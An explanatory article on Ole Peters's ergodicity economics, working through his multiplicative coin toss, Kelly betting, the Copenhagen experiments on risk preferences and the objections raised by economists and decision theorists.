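# Ole Peters's coin toss and the ergodicity critique of expected value

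## The coin toss worked through, from the full stake to the Kelly stake

Ergodicity economics is a research programme in the theory of choice under risk, founded by Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute. Its standard illustration is a coin toss. A fair coin multiplies a player's entire wealth by 1.5 on heads (a 50% gain) and by 0.6 on tails (a 40% loss), and the next round starts from whatever the player has left. Peters (2012) presented the game in *Time, for a change*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, and later developed it with the particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue from it that a person should judge gambles by how wealth grows over time.

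The ergodicity critique challenges the habit of judging a gamble by its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Physicists also call this the ensemble average, because it is the average over very many players who play in parallel. In the talk *Ergodicity Economics*, Peters describes building it by averaging more and more runs of the game at each moment until the noise disappears. A risk-neutral player, who values every gamble at its expected value with no allowance for spread or possible ruin, accepts this coin toss every time, and almost everyone who does so ends up with next to nothing.

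### Two rounds, then a hundred

Each toss multiplies wealth by a growth factor, which is 1.5 for heads and 0.6 for tails. The average of the two is 1.05, so $100 has an expected value of $105 after one toss. Over two tosses, two heads multiply wealth by 2.25, one head and one tail by 0.9 in either order, and two tails by 0.36. The average of these four equally likely results is 1.1025, or 1.05 squared, so the expected value has again grown by 5%. Yet three of the four results are losses, as Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*.

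In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters follows a player who starts with $100, tosses heads and has $150, then tosses tails, loses 40% and has $90. In the other order, the player drops to $60 and then rises to $90. Either way, the player loses 10% over the two rounds. If two players had each started with $100, and one had tossed heads and the other tails, they would have averaged $105 after one round. In *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, Abramowitz (2025) draws the same contrast between playing many games side by side, each with its own stake, and playing them one after another with the same money.

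For a longer game the reasoning runs as follows. After T rounds with H heads, starting wealth has grown by a factor of

1.5^H × 0.6^(T−H).

The tosses are independent, so the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values, 1.05^T. A single player's factor per round is the T-th root of the product, which is 1.5^(H/T) × 0.6^(1−H/T). By the law of large numbers the share of heads, H/T, approaches one half as the rounds go on, with probability one. The factor per round therefore approaches

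√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5% a round. The logarithm of that number, ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053, is the time-average growth rate of the game: the rate at which one player's wealth grows or shrinks per round over a very long run.

Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024) give a compact version of this derivation in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, but they overstate one step when they write that the law of large numbers makes both outcomes appear equally often. The proportions of heads and tails converge to one half, but the gap between their counts typically widens, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The loss of 5% a round builds up in proportion to the number of rounds, so it eventually outweighs any ordinary run of luck.

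Other odds and growth factors can produce the same result. Koolen (2023), in *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale*, takes a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and multiplies wealth by 1.1 on heads and 0.25 on tails. The expected factor is 1.015, so a dollar has an expected value of about $3 million after 1,000 rounds, but the chance of still having at least a dollar is about one in 27,000. A product of independent random factors settles around the value that the average logarithm gives, which can be far below the expected value.

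A player who starts with $100 and plays a hundred rounds of Peters's game has an expected final wealth of $100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150. The median player tosses 50 heads and ends with $100 × 0.9^50, about 52 cents. Roughly 14% of players come out ahead, which takes at least 56 heads, since 55 leave only about $50. Over the long run this share shrinks towards zero, though it does not fall with every round. After three rounds, for example, half the players are ahead again, because two heads and a tail multiply their money by 1.35. After 1,000 rounds about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

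### Who holds the average

In *The psychological and genes’ eye view of ergodicity economics*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins (2024) simulated the game with 10,000 players, who each started with $100 and played a hundred tosses. In his simulation, 86% of players lost money and the median player finished with $0.52, both as the exact calculation predicts. Of the twenty players whose paths he plotted, one finished ahead. But the average over all 10,000 was $22,303, about 70% above the true expected value.

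A crowd of 10,000 is far too small to estimate the expected value reliably here. Each possible number of heads contributes to the expected value its probability times the wealth it brings. In that product, every head counts for 1.5 and every tail for 0.6, so the contributions centre on a share of 1.5/2.1, or about 71 heads in 100. A player with 71 heads ends with about $117 million. Players with 71 or more account for over half of the expected value, but only about one player in 62,000 gets that many. About 85% of simulations the size of Collins's have no such player, and their average usually falls well short of $13,150. When one does appear, the average overshoots. Collins's whole crowd held about $223 million, which one or two such players are enough to produce. He also mentions, but leaves aside, a sudden drop in the average towards the end of the run. This probably happened because one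 or two players held most of the money, so a few tails for them pulled down the crowd's average.

*Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page from Clark University, has students discover this using factors of 2 and ½. With few trials, the sample lacks the rare extreme products. With more trials, a few appear and the observed average jumps around. It settles on its true value only after a great many trials.

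The physicist Sidney Redner argued in 1990 that the number of parallel players needed for their average to come close to the expected value grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For this coin, every additional hundred rounds multiplies that number by more than ten thousand.

So the result depends on whether the number of players or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. If the number of players grows without limit while the number of rounds stays fixed, the average grows at 5% a round. If the number of players is fixed, even at a billion, and the rounds go on, the average eventually shrinks, because it can never exceed the wealth of the richest player and every player's wealth shrinks towards zero. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, proved the corresponding result for a continuous-time analogue of the coin toss, in which random shocks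 proportional to wealth disturb steady growth. For any finite number of players, the average eventually follows the growth rate of a single player. In their simulations, each doubling of the number of players delayed the average's fall below its starting level by about the same amount of time. They also found that the average departs from the expected value somewhat earlier than Redner's estimate implies.

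### Ruin, and the additive version

Wealth never reaches zero in this game, because a losing toss still leaves the player with 60 per cent of what they had. "Ruin" here means a fall in wealth below any level that matters. With probability one, the player's wealth eventually drops below any given positive level and stays there. The median player, starting with $100, is down to a cent after about 175 rounds. With real currency the game would end at that point, but the model treats money as infinitely divisible.

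These results come from the game's multiplicative dynamics. Each round multiplies current wealth, so gains and losses compound. Under additive dynamics, each round adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Collins also ran that version, with players gaining $50 for heads and losing $40 for tails. After a hundred rounds the average was $602 and the median $600, and 87% of the players had gained. The expected value is a good guide to how nearly everyone ends this game. But 5,433 of the 10,000 players fell below zero at some point along the way, which cannot happen in the multiplicative game.

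To describe the difference, Peters and Gell-Mann adapt a term from physics. They call a quantity an ergodic observable if its expected value stays constant and its average over time for one player converges to that expected value with probability one. Wealth itself is not ergodic under either additive or multiplicative dynamics. Under additive dynamics, the change in wealth per round is ergodic, since the expected change is $5 and a player's average gain over a long game approaches $5 a round. Under multiplicative dynamics, the change in dollars is not ergodic, because it depends on how rich the player has become. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies.

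### Staking a fraction

So far the player has had to bet everything. Suppose now that the player may stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth in each round and keep the rest out of play. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The expected factor is 1 + 0.05f, which rises with every increase in f, so a risk-neutral player still stakes the lot. The time-average growth rate is

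g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), hence 0.5 − 0.2f = 0.4 + 0.2f, and f = 0.25. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) includes the same result as a lemma. This fraction, called the Kelly stake, gives the highest time-average growth rate. At 25% the growth factors are 1.125 and 0.9, and wealth grows in the long run by about 0.6% a round. At 50% they are 1.25 and 0.8, whose product is exactly 1, so long-run growth is zero.

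| Stake | Expected factor per round | Long-run factor per round | Expected value of $100 after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0125 | 1.006 | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | 1.025 | 1.000 | $1,181 | $100 |
| 75% | 1.0375 | 0.981 | $3,970 | $14.79 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.949 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. For small stakes, g(f) is close to 0.05f − 0.10f². The gain from favourable odds rises in proportion to the stake, while the loss from volatility rises with its square, so beyond some point a larger stake lowers the growth rate even though the game is favourable. Players who bet the Kelly stake can still lose money over a hundred rounds. They need at least 48 heads to come out ahead, and about 31% of them toss fewer.

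The rule is sixty years older than most of the discussion of Peters's coin. Kelly (1956) derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* while seeking a result in communication theory. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers have them. The wire is noisy and is right with probability q, and the gambler can bet at even money. Staking everything on each tip maximizes expected capital, but a wrong tip takes the entire stake, so the gambler ends up literally broke with probability one. The fraction with the highest growth rate is 2q − 1, which is 20% of the gambler's capital if the wire is right 60% of the time. Kelly showed that the resulting growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, in Claude Shannon's sense.

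Kelly claimed that if two gamblers play forever, and one always stakes the growth-maximizing fraction while the other stakes any different fixed fraction, the first will with probability one eventually get ahead and stay ahead. This can take many rounds. In Peters's game, a player who stakes 50% is ahead of the Kelly player after 100 rounds in about 31% of cases, and after 1,000 rounds in about 4%.

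Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. The economist Paul Samuelson later objected to Kelly betting on much the same ground. Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and he said his reason had nothing to do with the value the gambler places on money. He also gave an additive example, in which a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and he does not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximize expected value on each bet.

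Kelly's proof covered only rivals who bet a fixed fraction of their wealth. In 1961 Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* also allowed strategies that change with the results so far. Breiman divided a rival's wealth by the Kelly player's and showed that this ratio converges to a finite limit with an expected value of at most one, whatever the rival does. The limit is zero if the rival's strategy does not approach Kelly's in the long run. In Peters's game, a rival who bets the full stake gains a third relative to the Kelly player on heads (1.5/1.125) and loses a third on tails (0.6/0.9). The expected ratio is therefore exactly one in every round, but the ratio still goes to zero with probability one.

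Breiman also studied how long it takes to reach a target. As the target grows, the Kelly rule comes to minimize the expected number of rounds, and no other strategy can beat it by more than a fixed number of rounds, however large the target. He credited Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing the critical fraction, below which a fixed-fraction player's fortune grows without limit and above which it goes to zero. In Peters's coin toss the critical fraction is 50%. These results are about very long games and very large targets. Breiman worked out a different strategy for a player who wants the best chance of reaching a given sum in a given number of tosses, in which the size of the bet varies with the player's fortune and the tosses remaining.

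### Sharing after each round

There is another way to make the game grow, and it leaves everyone staking everything. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, consider organisms, or people, who grow separately for one step, pool what they have, divide it equally and start again. Applied to the coin toss, with a separate coin for each player, two players who share have three possible results in a round. Both toss heads with probability ¼, and each then has 1.5 times as much as before. Both toss tails with probability ¼, and each has 0.6 times as much. With probability ½ they toss one of each, and after sharing both have 1.05 times as much. The long-run factor is

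1.5^¼ × 1.05^½ × 0.6^¼ ≈ 0.998,

so the loss of 5% a round has nearly disappeared. For three players the possible factors are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, with probabilities ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛, and the long-run factor is about 1.016. Three people who would each have lost almost everything alone now grow richer by 1.6% a round, which is better than one player can do at the Kelly stake. Ten players reach about 1.04, and as the group grows the factor approaches 1.05.

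Sharing leaves each player's expected value unchanged at 1.05 a round. Peters and Adamou observe that, judged by expected value, a player who has just tossed heads even has a reason to leave, because keeping the winnings has a higher expected value than dividing them. But sharing makes the swings smaller. In their continuous-time model, fluctuations reduce long-run growth by σ²/2 for a player alone, where σ measures the size of the fluctuations, and by σ²/(2N) for each member of a group of N.

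The players have to share their money after every round. If three players toss alone for a thousand rounds and only then pool their money, they have almost nothing left to divide. The coins have to be independent as well, because players who bet on the same toss win and lose together, so pooling makes no difference. Peters and Adamou also assume that sharing costs nothing. In the coin toss, a group of three could lose about 1.5% of its wealth each round to the costs of sharing before its growth stopped. A pair's wealth doesn't grow even when sharing is free.

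## Peters's argument for judging gambles by growth over time, and the experiments on people

A large group of players who share their money after every round will receive close to the expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann accept this as a good reason to use an expected value. The only other reason they accept is that the quantity is an ergodic observable, meaning that its expected value equals its average over time for a single player. Most people who face a gamble don't share the result with anyone, so the case for judging gambles by growth over time depends on ergodicity.

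### How a gamble repeats

Economists usually describe a gamble as a list of possible changes in wealth, each with its probability. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that this list doesn't fully specify the problem. A player with $100 stands to win $50 or lose $40 on the first toss of both Peters's game and its additive version. Yet over a long run, the player's money shrinks in Peters's game and grows in the additive version.

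Their method therefore starts with how the gamble repeats. The person then finds a transformation of wealth whose change per round is independent of earlier rounds and has the same distribution every time. This change is the ergodic observable. It is the change in dollars for additive dynamics and the change in the logarithm of wealth for multiplicative dynamics. The person picks the option with the highest expected value of this observable, which means accepting the additive game and refusing the multiplicative one.

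Peters and Gell-Mann hold that people can choose their gambles but not how those gambles repeat. They think multiplicative dynamics usually describe wealth better than additive ones. An additive model gives a millionaire and a penniless person the same chance of gaining $10,000, whereas a multiplicative model gives them the same chance of gaining 1%. For small stakes the two criteria mostly agree. The logarithmic criterion accepts the toss that wins $50 or loses $40 if the person's wealth W is more than $200, because (1 + 50/W)(1 − 40/W) is then greater than 1.

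Economists also study one-shot gambles, which are not part of any sequence. Peters and Gell-Mann call this set-up ill-conceived because every real gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. They allow an exception for a player who will die right after the toss and does not believe in an afterlife, and say their method has little to offer in that case. Gambles do have consequences, but this does not mean that the future consists of the same gamble repeated, as the calculation assumes.

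### From Huygens to Menger

Peters and Gell-Mann retell the history of decision theory to explain why this view was overlooked for so long. In 1657 Christiaan Huygens wrote that a choice between two closed hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven, was worth five shillings to him, which is the gamble's expected value. They consider this the right answer for additive dynamics and think it suited the small dice bets from which the theory grew.

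In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a lottery that pays $1 if a coin lands heads on the first toss, $2 if the first head comes on the second toss, $4 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket, a puzzle known as the St Petersburg paradox. In 1738 Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people judge money by its usefulness, or utility, and that the utility of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. This makes utility the logarithm of wealth. His idea grew into expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, in which a person uses a utility function to value each outcome and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

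Peters and Gell-Mann point out that Daniel Bernoulli's own formula was slightly different. He compared the expected gain in utility from a free ticket with the utility lost in paying for it. The difference can change a decision. Suppose someone with $250 can buy a $40 ticket that pays $90 or nothing on a fair coin toss. The expected change in the logarithm of the buyer's wealth is about +0.004, so the ticket is worth buying, but Bernoulli's formula gives about −0.02, which means declining it. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace replaced Bernoulli's formula with the expected net change in utility without saying so, and later writers followed him. Laplace's version is the same as the time-average growth rate under multiplicative dynamics, though he still took the logarithm for a fact about how people value money.

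The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that logarithmic utility fails too, because a lottery whose payouts rise fast enough still has infinite expected utility. He concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Prominent economists accepted this conclusion, which rules out both of the criteria that Peters and Gell-Mann want to keep. The two reply that Menger ignored the ticket price. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a player who judges gambles by it never pays a price that could leave them with nothing.

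This reply narrows Menger's point without removing it. Suppose a lottery pays e^(2^n) dollars when the first head comes on toss n, so the prizes are $7.39, $54.60, $2,981 and so on. A person with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would give all of it for a ticket, and three times in four would be left with less than $55. Their other reply, that nobody can pay out unlimited sums, is better. If the lottery's owner has a quadrillion dollars, which is more than the world's wealth, the expected logarithm of the person's wealth after buying the ticket is about 6.1. Keeping the $1,000 gives 6.9, so the person doesn't buy the ticket, and the utility function needs no upper limit.

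### The growth rate and the utility function

In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, which *Nature Physics* published in 2019, Peters extends the argument beyond the additive and multiplicative cases. He begins without any risk. A job that pays $2,000 a month beats one that pays $12,000 a year, and a savings account that pays 1% a month beats one that pays 4% a year. Both comparisons divide a change by the time it takes, but for the salary the change is in dollars and for the account it is in the logarithm of dollars. He writes the general growth rate as

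g = Δv(x)/Δt,

where x is wealth and v is an increasing function, chosen so that g stays constant when there is no randomness. He then adds noise of constant size to v. The growth rate now fluctuates, but it is an ergodic observable.

Expected utility theory has a formula of the same form, with a utility function in place of v. Under additive dynamics, someone who maximizes growth makes the same choices as a risk-neutral person. Under multiplicative dynamics, they make the same choices as a person with logarithmic utility. Peters derives the function from the way wealth grows, whereas in expected utility theory it describes a person's tastes. "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are," he writes. On his account, the same person would look brave in an additive setting and scared in a multiplicative one.

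In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) prefer one wealth process to another if, after a long enough wait, it will almost certainly have left the person richer. They prove that for any increasing and sufficiently smooth utility function, there is some form of wealth growth under which maximizing expected utility also maximizes the time-average growth rate. Square-root utility, which Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728, fits wealth whose fluctuations are proportional to the square root of its level. Even maximizing exponential utility, which makes a person seek out risk, maximizes growth if fluctuations shrink as people get richer, because those who become rich then tend to stay rich.

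The converse does not hold for every kind of growth. If wealth follows dx = a(x)dt + b(x)dW, with a trend a(x) and random shocks of size b(x), a suitable v exists only if

a(x) = b(x)[c + b′(x)/2]

for some constant c. An investor whose savings have a trend of μx and shocks of σx meets this condition. Add a steady salary w, so that the trend becomes w + μx, and the condition fails, because the right-hand side contains only multiples of x. So a person with a wage and some investments, hardly an exotic case, has no v in this sense. Collins likewise notes that a mix of additive and multiplicative bets has no easy ergodic observable, and he studies such mixes by simulation.

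Almost any utility function matches some form of growth, so a person's caution alone can never count against the theory. Peters and Adamou suggest that people's behaviour reveals the dynamics they believe they face. An experimenter can test the theory by changing the dynamics, which should also change people's apparent utility functions.

### A reframing or a 350-year-old error

Peters makes a modest claim and a much stronger one, sometimes on neighbouring pages. The modest claim is that ergodicity is a useful way to frame known mathematics, which he credits to others. Euclid knew that the geometric mean is smaller than the arithmetic mean, William Whitworth applied this to gambling in 1870, and Kelly published his rule in 1956.

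The strong claim is that economics went wrong at its foundations: "the core mistake is 350 years old". Peters argues that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity without checking for it. He says that by averaging over possible outcomes, the theory treats people as if they could pool their resources with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Economists answer that the theory assumes neither ergodicity nor this kind of pooling. The mapping between v and utility supports only the modest claim. The strong claim also requires the premise that an average matters to a decision only if somebody can receive it, over time or by sharing.

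In a revision dated September 2026, Peters and Adamou still make the strong claim that a person who maximizes expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless the utility function matches the dynamics. As stated, this is false. For example, a player with the utility function −1/x, which is more cautious than the logarithm, would stake about 12.5% of wealth on each round of Peters's coin toss if free to choose the stake. Wealth would then grow in the long run by about 0.47% a round, compared with 0.62% at the Kelly stake, and utility would rise with it.

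### The Copenhagen experiments

Oliver Hulme's team at the Danish Research Centre for Magnetic Resonance ran the first test in the summer of 2017, as part of a brain-imaging study. In *The Copenhagen experiment*, a blog post he wrote before the results came out, Peters says he had no part in designing or running the test.

To read a utility function off people's choices, the team used the formula

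u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

in which η measures risk aversion. At η = 0 a person is risk-neutral, and as η approaches 1 the formula becomes the logarithm. People who maximize growth should therefore have an η of 0 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics. People with one fixed utility function should have the same η in both, whatever its value.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested 18 people on two days each. Participants began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and spent about an hour in a scanner watching abstract images change that sum. On the additive day, each of nine images added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each of nine new images multiplied the sum by a fixed factor between about 0.45 and 2.24. Participants then made 312 choices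 between two gambles, each with two equally likely images, without seeing the outcomes. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the results to the participant's money.

Across 11,232 choices, the fitted η came close to both predictions. It rose for every participant, by an average of 1.001, where the theory predicts 1. The raw choices fit the theory less well. A person with linear utility would choose differently from one with logarithmic utility in only 25 of the 312 trials. Participants took the logarithmic option in 72% of these trials on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they took it in 49%, although the theory predicts that they would favour the linear option. The shift between days is clear, but the trials that test risk neutrality most directly do not show risk neutrality on the additive day.

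Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, redesigned the experiment to answer its critics. Peters was an author this time, along with Hulme. The team registered the design in advance and recruited 68 people, then dropped eight who had learned the images poorly and two who did not meet the entry criteria. Wealth started at 1,000 points, stayed on the screen and changed after every choice. Collins, who had criticized the first experiment, called the outcome "a strong result" when the preprint appeared in 2024.

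| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per person in each environment | 312 | 160 |
| Outcomes | Hidden until the end of the day | Shown after each choice |
| Payment | 0 to 2,000 kroner a day | 0 to 5,000 kroner in all |
| Fitted η, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fitted η, multiplicative | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Participants whose η rose | All | All |

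The multiplicative estimate in the second study is fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.46. The unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitting method pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average for that session, so someone with noisy choices will tend to show the group's shift. Personality still played a part, as people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

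Evidence from other teams is thin. Skjold and colleagues know of only one further experiment that varied the dynamics. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people which gambles they would choose, and put some of them under time pressure. Time pressure made no difference with additive gambles. With multiplicative ones, they found that hurried people more often chose the option with the higher growth rate. They read this as evidence of good intuition, though it also means that people with time to think did worse by the growth standard. Skjold and colleagues also cite a betting game by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey in which players staked about 15% of their money on average, when the Kelly stake was 20%. The players varied widely, and the game had no additive version for comparison.

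### Other explanations for the shift

Both Copenhagen experiments are strong evidence against the simple model in which people apply a fixed utility function to their money in the game and judge each choice by itself. The experiments do not show that people aim at long-run growth, because several other explanations predict a shift in the same direction.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, point to ambiguity in the first experiment. Participants had to work out the possible outcomes of their gambles from remembered images, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot judge. Compounding is harder to judge than addition, so this reluctance should be greater in the multiplicative environment. Collins raises a similar doubt about the second experiment, which also used images. Skjold and colleagues checked that participants could pick the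 better of two images equally well in both sessions, but they acknowledge that this requires knowing only how the images rank.

A participant who knew only how the images ranked could produce the main result. In the first experiment, the nine additive amounts were evenly spaced in kroner and the nine factors were evenly spaced in logarithms. Someone who ranks the images from 1 to 9 and picks the gamble with the higher total rank will therefore make choices that fit linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day, without thinking about growth. The spacing in the second experiment is less regular but follows roughly the same pattern.

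The payment rules could have pushed people the same way. In the first experiment, the ceiling of 2,000 kroner limited large wins, which discourages risk, and the floor of zero limited large losses, which encourages it. Only additive losses could take a participant below the floor, so anyone who anticipated these limits had a reason to take more risk on the additive day. Skjold and colleagues describe their payment as proportional to final points, but Collins reports that it depended on a player's share of the points among ten participants. If the ten share 5,000 kroner and the other nine have 1,000 points each, a player with 1,000 points gets 500 kroner, one with 10,000 gets about 2,630, and one with 100,000 gets about 4,590. Under this rule, each extra point adds less money as a player's total grows, which matters most in the multiplicative session, where wealth can grow many times over.

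Doctor and colleagues also object to analysing choices round by round, because participants receive only a final payout and expected utility theory, they argue, applies to that payout. A person with one fixed utility function for the final payout can look less risk-averse in a long additive game, where many wins and losses of fixed size partly cancel. Meder and colleagues reply that nobody could have planned for the final payout, since participants knew neither which gambles would come nor how many. Looking two trials ahead would lower the apparent η of a person with logarithmic utility only from 1 to about 0.98. That rules out exact planning as the explanation, but participants may still have sensed, without calculating, that fixed gains and losses even out. The second experiment updated wealth after every choice but still paid participants based on their final total, so it does not settle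 the dispute.

Doctor and colleagues also point out that Meder and colleagues tested prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, without its rule for how people weight probabilities. This omission weakens the comparison between theories, but it is a less serious problem because a fixed weight on even odds cannot explain why behaviour changed between environments.

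Both analyses count only the money in the game, and the abstract of the version published in 2021 limits its claim to "in-game wealth". Collins observes that participants who choose this way are treating the experiment as separate from the rest of their finances. Economists see this behavior in many experiments on risk, but it is a psychological explanation of the kind Peters hoped to avoid. The most that anyone could win in the second experiment was 5,000 kroner, about $730, which is small compared with most people's savings and future earnings. For stakes that small, maximizing growth leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing expected value, so participants who wanted their total wealth to grow as fast as possible should have been close to risk-neutral about the money in both sessions.

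## The objections of economists and decision theorists, and the replies

The Copenhagen experiments tested whether people behave as Peters predicts. Most of the economists who answered him instead disputed his account of expected utility theory and his claim that a sensible person maximizes growth.

### Averages that nobody receives

Doctor and colleagues complain that Peters attacks a theory economists do not hold. Expected utility theory covers a choice that one person makes once, with no one else involved. The expected utility of an option is a score for ranking it, and nobody has to receive it. They think Peters talks of "multiverse clones" because he treats expected utility as a payoff that somebody must receive.

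John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known justification of expected utility theory in the 1940s. It starts from four conditions on preferences. Completeness means that a person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them settles the choice. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem derives this average from the conditions instead of assuming it, and since none of the conditions involves time, the result does not depend on ergodicity.

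The coin toss is also consistent with expected utility theory. A person with logarithmic utility refuses to stake everything on it, because the expected change in utility is −0.053, which equals the time-average growth rate. A person with Cramer's square-root utility also refuses, but narrowly, because playing yields 0.9997 of the expected utility of staying out. The example is therefore evidence against risk neutrality and preferences close to it. The statistician Andrew Gelman took the economists' side in a blog post, *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020). He wrote that economists know one bet is a different decision from a series of 50 or 100, but granted that textbooks don't always cover the limits of utility theory. Rao wrote in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) that the St Petersburg paradox, which is prominent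 in Peters's account of the history, matters little to most economists and that they have many ways to resolve it.

Peters (2020) replied to Doctor and colleagues in *Nature Physics*. In their 2026 revision, Peters and Adamou argue that economists still need to explain how an average over imagined worlds relates to a person's actual experience. They offer growth maximization as an alternative set of axioms for expected utility, replacing assumptions about preferences with assumptions about how wealth changes. But if expected utility theory also follows from axioms about preferences, it does not depend on ergodicity, and the charge of a 350-year-old error fails for its modern form. Peters's method still has the advantage of specifying a utility function, at least for people who want to maximize growth, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave the function open.

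### When the long run takes 7,000 rounds

Doctor and colleagues also attack the aim of maximizing time-average growth, using an example that starts with $10,000 and lasts three rounds. Process A always multiplies wealth by 0.001 each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. In each round of process B, wealth grows tenfold with probability 0.9999 and shrinks by a factor of 10^200,000 with probability 0.0001. B yields $10 million with probability 0.9997 and otherwise practically nothing. Almost everyone would choose B, yet A has the higher time-average growth rate.

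Counting in powers of ten shows why. A loses three per round. B gains one in nearly every round, but about once in 10,000 rounds it loses 200,000, an average loss of 20 per round. B's growth rate is therefore about −19 per round, against −3 for A, so B ends up behind in a long enough game. But B stays ahead until the first disaster, and the chance of a disaster passes one half only after about 6,900 rounds. Doctor and colleagues point out that they can build such a case for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and more severe.

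Logarithmic utility, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed, also favours A, the thousandth of a cent, because the expected base-10 logarithm of final wealth is −5 under A and −53 under B. Someone with square-root utility would easily choose B. The example therefore supports the freedom to choose a utility function, which economists have and Peters gives up. It also depends on treating two worthless sums as enormously different. If the player has a single dollar outside the game and counts it as wealth, even logarithmic utility favours B.

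A milder version of the problem affects Peters's own coin. A player at the Kelly stake needs roughly 870 rounds for a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who never plays, which is about 17 years at one toss a week. In *Expected Growth Criterion*, a sympathetic attempt to put the programme on axioms, Lawson (2022) concedes that "life is pre-asymptotic". He suggests that a person could choose between two options with equal growth rates by picking the one that settles to its long-run rate sooner, but this doesn't help when the growth rates differ.

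Samuelson's objection would hold even if players did reach the long run. He argued in 1971, and again in 1979 in an article written almost entirely in words of one syllable, that a strategy can almost surely end ahead of the alternatives and still be wrong for a particular person. In Peters's coin toss, a player with square-root utility and $100 does best to stake 50% each round, however many rounds remain. In the long run, a Kelly player will almost surely end up with more money. But by the first player's utility function, 1,000 rounds at 50% are worth as much as a sure $24.8 million, while 1,000 rounds at the Kelly stake are worth only $1.1 million. For the first player, the rare enormous fortunes make up for the usual result, and the gap between the two values widens as the game gets longer.

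The median result of 1,000 rounds at the 50% stake is $100, the starting sum. Many people would find $24.8 million an absurd value for that gamble and may well conclude that they do not have square-root utility over such sums. This does not refute Samuelson's point, because they would be drawing that conclusion from their own preferences rather than from the law of large numbers. Toda, otherwise a harsh critic of Peters, grants in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2024) that the objection cannot persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory.

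### One bet or two

Two tosses of Peters's coin are also a single bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. Matthew Ford made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum in response to a proposal to judge single bets by expected value and repeated ones by growth. A player who cares only about the final sum can treat any game of fixed length as one bet, so the proposal gives two answers for the same game.

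Peters's own rule passes this test if wealth compounds. The average logarithm of the growth factor in the restated bet is ln 0.9, twice the figure for one toss. Both are negative, so the player refuses under either description. The answer changes if the dollar stakes stay the same each time the bet repeats. For someone with $100, the restated bet is a chance of losing $64, losing $10 or winning $125. The expected gain is $10.25, so the growth maximizer accepts when those amounts are fixed.

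Peters and Adamou accept this consequence, and write that expected utility theorists would call it irrational. This is too hard on their opponents, since different repetitions lead to different final fortunes, and anyone may treat those differently. Peters's approach is difficult to apply in practice because a person who gets an offer once often has no idea how it will repeat, and the recommended choice can depend on that.

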